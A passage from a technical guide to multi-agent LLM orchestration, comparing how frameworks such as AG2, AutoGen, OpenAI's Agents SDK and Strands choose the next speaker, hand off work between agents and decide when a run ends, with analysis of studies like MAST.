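The selector usually writes only a name, but it reads the whole history each time. If every turn adds 500 tokens, the selector reads a total of 22,500 tokens of history over the nine selections in a ten-round chat. In a twenty-round chat it reads 95,000, because doubling the length roughly quadruples the reading. AG2 lets developers shorten the history that the selector receives, or run the selector on a different model from the agents. The extra call to the selector matters much less when each agent makes many tool calls in a turn.

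### Rotation, chance, people and code

The other methods avoid the extra call, but they use less information or need somebody's time.

| Method | Information used | Cost of each selection | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | The order of the list | None | Gives turns to agents with nothing to do |
| Random choice | None | None | Picks an agent before its input exists |
| Human choice | The conversation and anything else the person knows | A person's time | The run waits when nobody is there |
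| Model's choice | The conversation, names and descriptions | About one model call | Misreads the situation or returns no usable name |
| Programmed function | Whatever the developer codes, usually the last speaker and certain words | Almost none | Meets a case or a wording that the developer did not foresee |

Rotation often takes fewer model calls than expected. If the three agents in the basketball example took turns in a fixed order, the search agent would get its third turn in round eight, and the planner would finish in round ten. That is ten model calls, compared with twelve with a selector, provided the four unnecessary turns do no harm. The advantage disappears as the team grows. With six agents, the same work would take 19 turns. An unnecessary turn can also use more tokens than a selector call, because an agent with nothing to do may still write a long reply that all the others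 must then read.

Random choice is hard to recommend when the work has any natural order. In a team of three, it takes three picks on average to reach the agent that should act next. Random choice is more useful as a baseline, because a model selector that does no better isn't worth the extra model calls.

Having a person choose the next speaker suits development, when someone is already watching and wants to learn which agent should speak at each point. Those choices can later serve as test cases for a function or model that selects the speaker. Relying on a person makes little sense for a system meant to run unattended.

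A programmed function works well when the workflow has recognisable stages. AG2's *Customized GroupChat flows* gives an example with a planner, an engineer, an executor that runs code, a scientist and a human administrator. The function sends the plan to the administrator, and if the reply contains "Approve", the engineer goes next. A message that contains Python code goes to the executor. If the executor reports `exitcode: 1`, the function returns to the engineer. Otherwise, the scientist goes next.

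These rules are easy to read and test, but they depend on exact text. An administrator who writes "I can't Approve this" would start the engineer, while one who writes "approve" in lowercase would send the work back to the planner. Code that fails with exit code 2 would go to the scientist as if it had succeeded.

An example from Microsoft has a similar weakness. Its function gives the turn to a writer once the researcher's message contains "I have finished", and otherwise lets the researcher continue. The researcher's instructions never mention that phrase, so the researcher might end with "That covers the main points" and get another turn. A more reliable function would check something the program itself records, such as whether a file exists or a tool call succeeded.

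Code and a model can also share the job of choosing the next speaker. In an example from Microsoft, a function returns to the planner after every specialist, and a model picks the speaker only when the planner has just spoken. This doesn't save money, because it makes two model calls between specialists' turns, one for the planner and one for the selector, while a model selector alone makes one. The extra call to the planner gives the developer a regular check on progress.

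A speaker-selection function that returns `None` leaves the choice to the model in AutoGen but ends the conversation in AG2. Anyone moving such a function between frameworks should check how the new one handles an empty result.

### AutoGen's pilot study of selector prompts

AG2's role-play wording comes from AutoGen, and the evidence for it is the pilot study by Wu and colleagues on 12 handmade tasks. In one task, the agents had to calculate the profit from buying 200 Apple shares at the lowest price of the past 30 days and selling them at the highest, then save the result to a file. The group chat consisted of a stand-in for the user, an engineer, a critic and a code executor.

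The study compared two prompts for the selector. One used the role-play style, and the other, which the researchers call task-based, put the roles, the chat history and the next speaker's task into a single prompt. A third system had no selector, only an assistant and a stand-in for the user. The researchers ran all three on the versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 available in 2023.

| Model | System | Tasks solved, out of 12 | Average model calls | Failures to terminate |
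|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Two agents | 8 | 9.9 | 9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Group chat, role-play prompt | 9 | 5.3 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Group chat, task-based prompt | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Two agents | 9 | 6.8 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | Group chat, role-play prompt | 11 | 4.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Group chat, task-based prompt | 8 | 4 | 0 |

The role-play prompt solved more tasks with both models. Wu and colleagues also write that it led to fewer model calls than the task-based prompt, but according to their appendix it used more, at 5.3 against 4 with GPT-3.5-turbo and 4.5 against 4 with GPT-4. It used fewer calls only than the two-agent system. The role-play prompt compares better when calls are counted per solved task. With GPT-4, it needed about 4.9 calls for each success, while the task-based prompt needed 6. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the two were nearly equal, at 7.1 and 6.9.

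Twelve tasks are too few to show which prompt works better. Even the larger gap, 11 successes against 8, would arise by chance about one time in three if the two prompts were equally good. The models are also more than three years old, and a current model may not need role-play to understand that it should return a name. The study gives developers a reason to try both styles of prompt, but not to expect role-play to do better.

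### Choosing the conversation's state and speaker together

An ordinary selector decides who speaks without deciding what the group should be doing. Chen, You and colleagues (2024), in *Internet of Agents*, combined the two decisions. Their framework connects agents from different developers through group chats, and a model chooses the next state of the conversation together with the next speaker:

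(sₜ₊₁, cₜ₊₁) = f(Mₜ, sₜ)

Here Mₜ is the set of messages exchanged up to step t, and sₜ is the current state. The function f is a call to a language model, which returns the next state, sₜ₊₁, and the next speaker, cₜ₊₁. Each agent has a wrapper with its own model that makes this decision, so the framework has no central selector. The message has a separate field for the chosen speaker's name, so the program does not have to search for it in free text.

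The conversation has five possible states:

- In discussion, where every conversation starts, the agents exchange ideas and clarify the task.
- In synchronous assignment, an agent receives a task and the chat pauses until it is done.
- In asynchronous assignment, an agent receives a task while the others go on talking.
- In "pause & trigger", the chat waits for particular asynchronous tasks to finish.
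- In conclusion, the group produces its final summary and the conversation ends.

The states are useful because the right speaker often depends on them. If the planner gives the coder a function to write, there may be nothing worth discussing until the code exists. Synchronous assignment stops the other agents from talking in the meantime, which a selector that must always name a next speaker cannot do. If the reviewer could prepare test cases with the planner while the coder works, asynchronous assignment allows it.

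After several asynchronous assignments, the models sometimes failed to switch to the waiting state and kept repeating or rephrasing earlier messages. Chen and colleagues tested 153 open-ended tasks with a November 2023 preview version of GPT-4. Communication cost $0.53 per task, out of a total of $0.99. When the researchers removed the repetitions by hand, the communication cost fell to $0.28.

On those tasks, the framework combined two existing agents, AutoGPT and Open Interpreter. A GPT-4 judge preferred its results to AutoGPT's in 76.5% of cases and to Open Interpreter's in 63.4%. The improvement was expensive compared with running either agent alone, which cost $0.39 per task for AutoGPT and $0.16 for Open Interpreter. The comparison covers the whole framework, including how it forms teams and divides tasks, so it doesn't show how much the joint choice of state and speaker contributed.

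### Agents that bid to speak

In a bidding system, each agent rates its own need to speak next, and the program gives the turn to the highest bidder. *Who Speaks Next?* (Nonomura and Mori, 2024) describes an earlier example, Werewolf Arena, whose developers objected that AutoGen's selector gives the agents no autonomy. Bidding also draws on private knowledge, since an agent may have a relevant fact that it hasn't yet mentioned, while a central selector has only the conversation and the agents' descriptions.

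Swarms, a framework for building teams of agents, has a group chat in which agents bid to speak. In each turn, every agent reads the conversation and returns a draft reply with a score between 0 and 1 for how useful that reply would be. The program posts the draft with the highest score and discards the rest. By default, Swarms subtracts 0.3 from the score of the agent that has just spoken, and a score must then clear a threshold of 0.5. An agent therefore has to give its draft a score of about 0.8 or higher to speak twice in a row. If no score clears the threshold, the chat ends.

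Bidding costs more as the team grows because every agent makes a call each turn. A team of six makes six calls and discards five drafts. A model selector and the chosen agent together make about two calls per turn, whatever the team's size, so the two methods make about the same number of calls when there are only two agents. Swarms collects the bids in parallel, so a turn takes only as long as the slowest bid, but the discarded drafts still cost money.

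Bidding also depends on the agents' estimates of their own usefulness. An agent that habitually scores itself at 0.9 will speak too often, and the default penalty only lowers its score to 0.6 for one turn. Technical faults are harder to notice. Swarms treats a malformed bid as a score of zero and gives no message, so a faulty agent looks like one that chose to stay silent. This keeps a single bad reply from crashing the run, but if every bid were malformed, the chat would end as it does when no agent has anything to add. Logging malformed bids separately would let a developer tell the two cases apart.

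### Questions that oblige an answer

People in conversation rarely need a chairman, because what one person says often determines who speaks next. Nonomura and Mori based their speaker selector on rules that the sociologists Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson described in 1974. If the current speaker picks someone, for example by asking them a question, that person has the right and the duty to speak next. If not, anyone may begin. If nobody does, the current speaker may continue.

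One test of these rules used a murder mystery game in which four agents played suspects, each with secrets and private aims. At every turn, each agent decided whether to speak or listen and rated the importance of its contribution from 0 to 9. Among the agents that wanted to speak, the one with the highest rating got the turn, a form of bidding. A separate model call then checked whether the new message asked something of a particular character. If it did, that character spoke next, regardless of the ratings, and was prompted to answer.

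The experiment compared three ways of choosing speakers, using 50 ten-turn conversations for each. In the first, the order was random within each round, so everyone spoke equally often. The second used the importance ratings alone. The third used the full rules, which relied on the ratings only when nobody had been addressed. GPT-4o generated the characters' lines and detected the questions, while GPT-3.5-turbo produced the ratings.

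Using the ratings alone worked badly because one agent could dominate. In a sample conversation, a character called Kozue took seven of the ten turns, asking questions without leaving room for answers, and ended by asking the same question twice. With random order, an agent that had been asked something often had to wait while others asked it more questions.

The full rules did better on most measures. GPT-4 counted the messages that broke the flow of conversation, such as by ignoring a question or changing the subject without explanation. Most conversations under the full rules had about one such message in ten turns, while the number ranged from one to eight under the other two methods. GPT-4 also rated the full rules higher for cooperation and diversity of content. The full rules beat the ratings alone on coherence but were not significantly better than random order.

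The researchers also scored the conversations, giving one point for each ordinary fact a character revealed, three for each sensitive one and ten for identifying a murderer. Conversations under the full rules scored around eight, compared with about four for the others. Since identifying a murderer alone was worth ten points, the characters in a typical conversation under the full rules revealed more clues but didn't solve the case.

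These results are hard to apply to a working team for two reasons. The full rules also instructed the addressed agent to respond, so some of the improvement may come from that instruction rather than the order of speakers. The experiment also had no central model selector like AG2's, which can read a question and pick whoever it addresses without a special rule. The results support giving the turn to whoever has been asked, but they don't show that a team needs such an elaborate method to do it. With four agents, each line of dialogue took seven model calls: four ratings, the line itself, a summary for long-term memory and the check for questions.

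Agents could instead mark the addressee in a fixed format that code can read, which would take less compute. In an AG2 counting game, the instructions tell nine agents to suggest the next speaker by writing "NEXT:" and a name, but a model selector still makes the final choice. If code followed the tag directly, the reviewer in the earlier example could address its question about cancelled orders to the planner, and no selector would have to infer who should handle it. This would be almost a handoff, since the speaker would choose who acts next.

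## Handing over control by tool call

In a handoff, the working agent names its successor, so the workflow needs no selector. The handoff call can be short. In a flight-refund run that Microsoft published for AutoGen, the travel agent's first output was a 14-token call to `transfer_to_flights_refunder` with no inputs. But the refund agent also needs to know what the customer wants and what has happened so far, and frameworks differ a lot in how much of that they pass on.

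### From the tool call to the next agent

The program gives each agent its transfer tools before the run starts. To hand off, the model only has to call one of them. Code then changes the active agent, assembles a context for it and calls its model, so a handoff can still fail after the first model has picked the right agent. In a library from the customer-support software company Chatwoot, the tool sets a flag called `pending_handoff`, and the loop that runs the agents checks the flag and switches agents.

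Tool descriptions matter here for the same reason that agent descriptions matter to a selector. In Microsoft's *A Tour of Handoff Orchestration Pattern* (2026), each description applies to a handoff between two particular agents, not to an agent. In its online shop example, a returns agent can escalate a case to a fraud agent through a tool with the description "Suspected return fraud or abuse." An orders agent could have a different reason for handing off to the same fraud agent. If the developer writes no reason, the framework uses the receiving agent's general description or just its name, which may not make clear when the model should hand off.

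OpenAI also lets developers turn a handoff on or off during a run with the `is_enabled` setting. A developer could use it to prevent the coder from handing off to the reviewer until the tests have run, which is more reliable than telling the coder to test first.

A program can't force a transfer on every turn because, as Microsoft explains, an agent that always had to call a transfer tool could not give a meaningful answer of its own. The model is therefore free to reply without a transfer, as the coder in the earlier example did by mistake. When that happens, an experimental "autonomous mode" in the Python edition of Agent Framework sends the agent a standard message, in place of the user's reply, telling it to continue.

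### Three frameworks compared

OpenAI and Microsoft create a separate tool for each successor. In the framework documented in Strands Agents' *Swarm Multi-Agent Pattern*, every agent has the same tool, `handoff_to_agent`, and fills in the successor's name, a message and some structured data.

| | Agents SDK (OpenAI) | Agent Framework (Microsoft) | Strands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer tools | One per successor | One per permitted route | One for all successors |
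| What the successor receives by default | The whole history | Messages from users and agents, without tool calls or results | A briefing with the handoff message, the original request, the earlier agents and their findings |
| How control returns | By another handoff | By another handoff | By another handoff |
| Two transfers in one reply | No documented rule | No documented rule | No documented rule |
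| Unknown successor | No transfer tool exists for it | No transfer tool exists for it | The model can write any name, and there is no documented rule for a wrong one |

None of the three returns control automatically. A developer reported this problem on OpenAI's forum, in a thread titled *Agents SDK*. A manager agent could hand off to two specialists, and the task needed both, but the run stopped after the first. The developer had to send another prompt to reach the second. The first specialist probably ended the run by replying normally instead of handing control back to the manager. Another user suggested turning the specialists into tools of the manager, which would make the manager a supervisor.

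In Microsoft's framework, the developer also has to decide which agent receives the user's next message. According to Microsoft, the .NET edition sends it to the starting agent unless the developer calls `EnableReturnToPrevious()`, while the Python edition sends it to the last specialist. If a refund agent asks a customer for an order number, the .NET default would send the answer to the triage agent, which would have to work out from the history what the number was for.

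A model can output several tool calls in one reply, so it can request more than one transfer at once. Chatwoot's library executes the first and ignores the rest. This keeps a single agent in control, but if a planner asks for a coder and then a test writer, it gets only the coder. Chatwoot describes the rule as protection against infinite loops, but two agents can still pass work back and forth with one transfer per reply.

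A transfer can also clash with an ordinary tool call made in parallel. In *Agent handoff fails when tool returning Agent runs in parallel*, a developer using LiveKit, a framework for voice agents, reported that both calls returned correctly but the handoff never completed. The old agent stayed active and the conversation looped. A forum reply called this behaviour undefined. The planner in Microsoft's stock-research example has the instruction "Handoff to a single agent at a time", which helps, but the model may not follow it. A program could enforce the rule by rejecting any reply that combines a transfer with another call, then asking the model again.

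A separate handoff tool for each agent makes unknown names less likely, because the model picks from a list of real agents. When the model writes the name as free text, it can easily write `reviewer` instead of `code_reviewer`. Docker likewise limits its handoff tool to agents the developer has declared in the same configuration file. A model can still call the wrong permitted agent, so Microsoft's claim that declared routes prevent misrouting is true only of routes the developer left out.

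Developers can write instructions that call for a handoff the workflow doesn't allow. In a sample from Microsoft's *Design agent handoff message schemas*, a risk assessor is instructed to hand unsuitable work back to the agent that reads company filings. The routes in the sample's last workflow only allow handoffs in the opposite direction, so the assessor would have no tool for following its instructions. The same routes include a credit analyst that no other agent can reach.

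### Full history, filtered history or a summary

Passing on the full history is the simplest choice. The next agent can look up anything in it, including details that seemed unimportant at the time. But the history takes up tokens and the model's attention. In Microsoft's stock-research run, the planner's prompt grew from 168 tokens at its first call to 1,037 at its last. The six model calls that made a handoff used 2,954 input tokens in total, more than half of the 5,483 used by all twelve calls. Old routing messages also add clutter, which is why LangChain's improved supervisor hid them from its specialists.

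A shared history may also lack something an agent wrote. The planner in that run had instructions to send its plan before handing off. Its first output was 149 tokens, while later transfer calls were 11 to 14, so it probably wrote the plan in the same reply as the transfer call. The printed conversation contains no plan, and the next agent's entire prompt, including its own instructions, was only 136 tokens, so the plan cannot have reached that agent in full. The flight-refund agent avoided this problem by sending its question to the customer first and then making the transfer in a separate model call.

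Filtering shortens the history by removing certain kinds of entry. OpenAI supplies a ready-made filter that removes tool calls, and developers can write others. The lost information is mostly evidence. For example, if the coder writes that all tests pass, a reviewer without the test output cannot notice that only one test ran.

Microsoft's *Ensure handoff reliability and context preservation*, a training unit, says every agent has the full conversation history when it takes over, but according to Microsoft's reference documentation for the framework, that history excludes all tool-related content. A database result therefore reaches the other agents only if the agent that looked it up also writes it in a message. The training unit does tell agents to return their findings in full as structured data, which is essential with this framework.

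A written summary is the shortest option and the riskiest. It leaves out whatever its writer didn't expect the successor to need, and the successor may have no sign that anything is missing. Repeated summaries make this worse, which Microsoft calls "context collapse". If each summary kept 80% of the important details, three in a row would keep about 51%. Microsoft's rule is never to summarise raw data more than once.

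A software update can change the context passed to every successor without anybody noticing, even if the team doesn't touch its own code. According to the release notes in *pypi openai-agents 0.7.0*, version 0.6.0 of OpenAI's Agents SDK condensed the earlier history by default, and version 0.7.0 made this optional.

Passing the full history is a sensible default for a chain of two or three handoffs. In longer runs, a written message works better if the successor can also read the user's original request and open the raw data. Strands Agents does part of this. In its example, a developer's script crashes while reading data, and the briefing includes the developer's request, the faulty line number, the error type and a suggested fix. A vague handoff message would then do less harm, because the successor would still have the request and the findings.

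### Writing the handoff message

Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example hands its objection about cancelled orders to the planner. If it wrote only "There is a problem with the totals", the planner would have to repeat the review to find the problem. This message gives the planner enough to act on:

| Part | Message | Risk if the reviewer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The user wants a function that reads `orders.csv` and returns the total for each customer. | The planner fixes the reviewer's problem but not the user's. |
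| Work done | The coder has written `customer_totals`. It reads the file and groups the orders correctly. | The agents redo finished work. |
| Evidence | Nine of the 212 orders are marked "cancelled". Customer 1041's total of £340 includes a cancelled order for £90. The full test output is in `review.log`. | The planner has to take the objection on trust. |
| Open question | Should cancelled orders count? Neither the request nor the plan has a rule for them. | An agent guesses, and the guess looks like a decision. |
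| Complete when | The plan has a rule for cancelled orders, the function follows it and a test covers it. | The agents stop too early or go on polishing. |

Microsoft proposes a similar list of required fields: the task, a summary of findings, the sending agent, its confidence from 0 to 1, the reason for the handoff, the expected output format and a time limit. The reason and the time limit are useful additions. But the list has no separate fields for evidence or open questions, and an output format is a poor substitute for a completion condition, since a wrong answer can be in the right format. The confidence score is the least useful field because the successor can't check it.

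A developer can make sure that a model fills in the fields by defining them as required inputs of the transfer tool. OpenAI supports this and gives an example in which an agent must provide a reason for escalating a case. A required field guarantees that the model writes something, but what it writes may still be false.

Where the sender should put the message depends on the framework. In Strands, it belongs in the tool call, because the program copies it into the successor's briefing. In Agent Framework, handoff calls never reach the other agents, so the sender has to write the message as ordinary text. In OpenAI's SDK, a message inside the tool call should reach a successor that receives the full history, but a filter that removes tool calls would probably remove the message too.

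### Six handoffs in a row

Small routing errors add up over a long run. If a run has six handoffs, each with an independent 95% chance of going to the right agent, and nothing corrects the errors, all six will be right in about 74% of runs (0.95⁶). Raising that to 95% would require each handoff to be right about 99.1% of the time.

The stock-research run contained six handoffs, three of which were returns to the planner that the specialists' instructions always required. If code made those three returns, the model would have only three choices left to make, and at 95% accuracy per choice, the chance of getting them all right would be 0.95³, or 86%. Halving the error rate on all six handoffs would achieve about the same but is probably much harder.

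Recovery can help even more. If an agent that receives work by mistake gets it to the right agent in a fraction *r* of cases, each handoff ends up right with probability 0.95 + 0.05*r*.

| Wrong handoffs that agents correct | Each handoff ends up right | All six end up right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 74% |
| Half | 97.5% | 86% |
| Four in five | 99% | 94% |

To hand over control, an agent needs to recognise work that isn't its own and have a tool for passing it on. Microsoft recommends that each agent's instructions list what is out of scope, and that the agent give a reason when it returns a task.

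Agents that are ready to reject work will also reject some that they should have kept. In the last row of the table, agents correct an average of 0.24 mistakes per run. If they also returned 5% of the correct handoffs, there would be about 0.29 needless returns per run, slightly more than the number of corrections. Each needless return requires extra model calls and could start two agents passing the task back and forth.

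The program can handle some failures itself. Microsoft suggests retrying the same agent after a temporary fault, trying a different one if the first was unsuitable, and passing the task to a central agent for human review after two failed attempts. These measures start only when the program detects a failure, such as a timeout or a refusal, so they won't start if the wrong agent accepts the task and writes a plausible answer. A second attempt may also repeat the first mistake, because a model that misread a vague tool description once will probably misread it again.

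The 74% also doesn't measure how often the whole task succeeds, because some wrong handoffs do no harm and the right agent can still do bad work.

### Handoff faults in open-source projects

The arithmetic covers only the choice of agent. Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) provide the largest collection here of faults in the software that carries out that choice, in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They studied GitHub issues, the reports and requests that people post on a software project's page, from 21 active multi-agent projects. Each project had at least 3,000 stars, ten contributors and 100 closed issues.

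These projects had 22,848 closed issues in November 2025. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, picked out 2,335 that seemed to concern multi-agent systems, and a manual review reduced these to 944.

The selection probably missed many relevant issues. In a trial on 500 random issues, two researchers found 102 relevant ones and the model found 110, but they disagreed on 48, so the model missed 20 of the researchers' 102. The manual review in the main study covered only issues the model had selected, so it could not recover any that the model missed. If the rate in the trial held for the full set, there would be about 4,700 relevant issues, five times as many as the study kept.

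Orchestration and execution problems were the largest of 17 categories, making up 22.0% of the 944 issues. They included 62 issues with coordination and handoffs and 40 control-flow errors, in which agents or tasks ran in the wrong order or stopped unexpectedly.

The 62 issues are 6.6% of the sample, but they can't show what share of handoffs fail, because nobody counted the handoffs that worked. One report may describe a bug that affected thousands of runs, and when a model picks the wrong agent without raising an error, users may never report it. Projects also differ in how much their users report. Google's Agent Development Kit supplied 142 of the issues in the sample, and ChatDev, a framework for writing software, supplied only six. Another 13.2% of the sample were requests for new features. The control-flow errors also aren't limited to peer-to-peer workflows. In one example, a fixed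 sequence of agents in Google's kit ran only the first.

The individual cases are more useful to a developer than the percentages. In PraisonAI, another agent framework, a receiving agent got no task because the program added the user's message to the history only after the model had processed the handoff. In Google's kit, an agent produced no output after a call to `transfer_to_agent` because the program misclassified events the agent needed and filtered them out.

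In both cases the model made the transfer, but the code then lost the information. Rehman and colleagues advise users to write explicit handoff prompts, but a better prompt would not have fixed either fault. Logging the exact context each successor received would have revealed them.

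## Deciding when the run ends

A termination condition usually checks for a sign that the work is finished, such as a specific word in a message. Agents can produce that sign while work remains, or finish the work without producing it.

### Seven ways to stop

A run may have several of these conditions at once.

| Way of stopping | What the program tests | What a positive result establishes |
|---|---|---|
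| Stop phrase | Whether a message contains certain text | An agent wrote the text |
| Reply without a tool call | Whether the model's output contains any tool calls | The agent requested no further action |
| Submitted answer | Whether an agent called the submission tool | An agent considers the work finished |
| No next speaker | Whether the selector returned an agent | The selector chose nobody, or failed |
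| Transfer to the user | Whether an agent passed control to the user | An agent wants something from the user |
| Programmed test | Whether the result passes the test | The result meets the requirements that the test covers |
| Turn, time or token limit | A count or a clock | Nothing about the work |

Only the programmed test examines the work itself.

The timing of a test also matters. AG2's *Ending a chat* explains that an agent checks for a stop phrase when it receives a message, before it replies. Attaching the check to the agent that writes the phrase therefore has no effect. When an agent with default settings finds the phrase, it asks a person whether to end the chat, so an unattended run would wait for an answer.

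AutoGen checks its stopping conditions once after each agent's response, according to Microsoft's *Termination*. A time limit therefore can't interrupt an agent mid-turn, and the token limit works only if the agents report their token use. Developers can join conditions with OR or AND. If they join a ten-message limit to an approval with AND, the run continues past ten messages until somebody approves.

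OpenAI's and Anthropic's loops both end when the model replies without a tool call, so the coder in the earlier example could end a run by failing to hand off. OpenAI's software also lets a developer require a structured final output from an agent, and the loop then continues until the agent produces one.

In AG2, a speaker-selection function ends the chat by returning `None`. Python functions also return `None` when they finish without reaching a return statement, so a case the developer forgot to handle would end the run by accident, as quietly as a planned stop.

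A transfer to the user may pause the run or end it. AutoGen can stop a run when an agent hands off to a named target, which lets the application collect the user's reply and resume. In AG2, if an agent returns control to the user but the developer hasn't configured one, the chat ends and the run looks complete, even though the agent's question went unanswered.

Microsoft says the .NET edition of Agent Framework has no programmable termination condition for handoffs. Instead, the developer creates a terminal agent with no handoffs of its own, and the workflow returns its output when that agent finishes a turn. This suits work with a clear endpoint, but if a case reaches the terminal agent by mistake, that agent can't hand it to another.

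### Finishing and stopping

AutoGen returns a stop reason with each result. Microsoft's sample runs stopped because the conversation reached three messages, a message mentioned "APPROVE" or the function `approve` ran. None of these conditions means the task was finished, so a program that counts every normal ending as a success will overstate the workflow's success rate.

In these samples, a writer agent writes a haiku about the weather in Paris and a critic comments on it. The first run had a limit of three messages, including the user's request, and stopped before the writer could respond to the critic. When Microsoft resumed the run with the same limit, the writer revised the poem, the critic wrote "APPROVE", and the writer took another turn to thank the critic, because the program did not test for approval. In a Microsoft sample for Agent Framework, a copywriter likewise thanks a reviewer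 who has already approved a slogan.

The critic's objection was also mistaken. The critic counted four syllables in "Gentle rain whispers", which has five, so the first draft already had the 5-7-5 pattern it asked for. Approval depends on an agent's judgement, and here a wrong judgement added an unnecessary round.

A run that reaches a limit can lose finished work. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer reported being unable to retrieve the final output or the last tool result after a run hit its turn limit, and said that retrying raised the same error. A program should therefore save each usable version of the work outside the run as the agents produce it.

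Some tasks can't be finished, so the termination condition needs to allow for them. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a run in which an assistant correctly objected that a maths problem about ribbon lacked the necessary figures. Its automated partner kept repeating the instruction to go on solving and put the answer in a box. The researchers later rewrote the assistant's prompt to permit the boxed answer "None".

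### How phrase matching fails

An agent can write a stop phrase that isn't a signal to stop, such as when it quotes its instructions, describes what it will do later or repeats text from a file. Stricter matching prevents some of these false stops but misses more genuine ones, as these messages from a reviewer show.

| Reviewer's message | Test: contains "approve" in any case | Test: is exactly "APPROVE" |
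|---|---|---|
| "I cannot approve this yet." | Stops wrongly | Continues |
| "I will write APPROVE when the cancelled orders are gone." | Stops wrongly | Continues |
| "APPROVE. The totals are right." | Stops | Continues wrongly |
| "The totals are right. No further comments." | Continues wrongly | Continues wrongly |

Microsoft's sample code for an approving agent in Agent Framework uses the first test. It also checks that the last message came from the reviewer, which prevents the writer from ending the run, but "disapprove" would still count as approval. A customer-service sample from Microsoft ends the run when the last message contains "welcome". The developer probably meant to match "You're welcome", but an opening message such as "Welcome to customer support" would also end the run.

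Developers can also restrict AutoGen's phrase test to messages from named agents, according to Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.conditions*. Without that setting, the test checks everyone's messages, probably including the user's request, since AutoGen's message limit counts that too. If the stop phrase is "APPROVE", a request for a function that prints "APPROVE" might therefore end the run before any agent writes the function.

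A run can at least as easily continue after its work is done. In *My Agent is not stopping even i use TERMINATE*, the developer sunilsvsnlr described two AutoGen agents, one of them a code executor, that carried on after the code had run successfully. One respondent suggested writing a custom termination condition. Such a condition could, for instance, check the code's result directly instead of waiting for a model to announce it.

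When an agent signals its decision with a tool call, the program doesn't have to interpret ordinary text. NexusLabs, which publishes a small add-on for Agent Framework, says it offers a condition that matches tool calls for this reason. In Microsoft's last haiku sample, the critic approves by calling a function named `approve`. The function takes no inputs and does nothing, so the call shows that the critic approved but not why. An agent can still make the wrong decision when it uses a tool call.

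### Stops that do not reach the whole run

An agent's stop instruction may fail to end the workflow. UMainLove, in *[Bug]: TerminateTarget ignored by AutoPattern*, reported an AG2 chat that should have ended after its second agent spoke, with three or four messages in all, but ran to its limit of ten rounds. AG2 ignored the stop because its code used the same empty value for "end the run" and "no instruction for what comes next". Moving the termination check to the group chat manager, which handles every message, avoided the problem.

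Limits can also fail to apply. If a developer writes a custom orchestrator for a group chat in Agent Framework, the program ignores any round limit or termination condition set in the builder, the code that assembles the workflow. The developer has to set both on the orchestrator itself. Counting the messages in a short test run that ought to stop would expose either fault.

### The chance of a false stop

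Giving every agent the right to stop is risky because each turn could end the run by mistake. If an agent wrongly ends the run with probability *p* on each turn, the chance of a false stop within *n* turns is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 2% and 20 turns, that is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

Suppose a second check must confirm every stop, and it too accepts unfinished work 2% of the time. If its errors are independent of the agent's, the chance that both are wrong on the same turn is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. The chance of a false stop within 20 turns falls to about 0.8%.

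That improvement depends heavily on the second check's errors being independent of the agent's. In the next table, the agent's error rate stays at 2%, while the number of its false stops that the second check also accepts varies.

| False stops that the second check accepts | Chance of a false stop in 20 turns |
|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 0.8% |
| 10% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 18% |
| All | 33% |

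Two copies of one model tend to misread the same things because they have the same training. Suppose that 2% of turns contain something that always misleads the model, such as a coder's report that all tests pass when only one test ran. Both copies would err on exactly those turns, so the second would catch none of the first copy's mistakes. If each copy instead erred at random on 2% of turns, the second would catch 98% of the first copy's mistakes. The error rate is the same in both cases, so to find out how much the second copy helps, a developer has to measure how often it accepts the first copy's mistakes.

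A model from another developer should share fewer of these weaknesses, but it may also accept the coder's report if it reads nothing else. Giving the second check better evidence, such as the full test output and the user's original request, will often help more than changing the model.

### The MAST study

Cemri and colleagues measured how often stopping goes wrong in practice. They created MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, from about 150 traces, which are complete logs of runs. The traces came from five systems and averaged more than 15,000 lines. Six experts each spent over 20 hours on the analysis. They started without fixed categories and continued until they found no new kinds of failure in further traces.

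Three annotators then went through three rounds of labelling five traces independently, discussing their disagreements and revising the definitions. By the final rounds their average Cohen's kappa was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The finished taxonomy has 14 kinds of failure.

The full dataset contains 1,642 traces from seven systems, too many to label by hand, so OpenAI's o1 model did most of the labelling. Its agreement with the human experts was lower, at a kappa of 0.77. It found 77% of the failures that the experts marked, and about 83% of its reports were correct.

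In the MAST results, missed termination accounts for 12.4% of failures, premature termination for 6.2% and step repetition for 15.7%. MAST's category for missed termination, "unaware of termination conditions", can also include an agent that misunderstands when to stop but doesn't prolong the run.

The 12.4% figure for missed terminations must be a share of all the failure labels, not of runs, although Cemri and colleagues describe their percentages as the prevalence of each failure in the 1,642 traces. The 14 percentages add up to 100, even though one run can have several failures. Also, 12.4% of 1,642 runs would be about 204, but the paper's breakdown of just 400 of those runs, all using freely downloadable models, contains 270 missed terminations.

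| 100 runs of each combination | Missed termination | Premature termination | Step repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev with Qwen2.5-Coder | 94 | 1 | 96 |
| MetaGPT with Qwen2.5-Coder | 3 | 47 | 35 |
| ChatDev with CodeLlama | 97 | 25 | 97 |
| MetaGPT with CodeLlama | 76 | 26 | 99 |

Missed termination makes up 14% of the labels in these 400 runs, but it occurred in about two-thirds of the runs. The 12.4% could therefore be badly wrong as a failure rate for a particular system.

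In the two Qwen rows, ChatDev and MetaGPT both simulate a software company with the same model, yet ChatDev nearly always ran past the point where it should have stopped, while MetaGPT often stopped too soon. ChatDev's agents talk in pairs until one of them writes a set marker, and MetaGPT passes work along an assembly line. The model alone can't explain the difference in results, but the systems differ in too many other ways to attribute it to their stopping rules.

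Agents that continue after finding the correct answer can also end up giving a wrong one. In one run, a maths question asked how much a man had spent at a market. The agents correctly worked out that he had spent $4,500, but then calculated how much money he had left and gave that amount, $5,500, as the answer.

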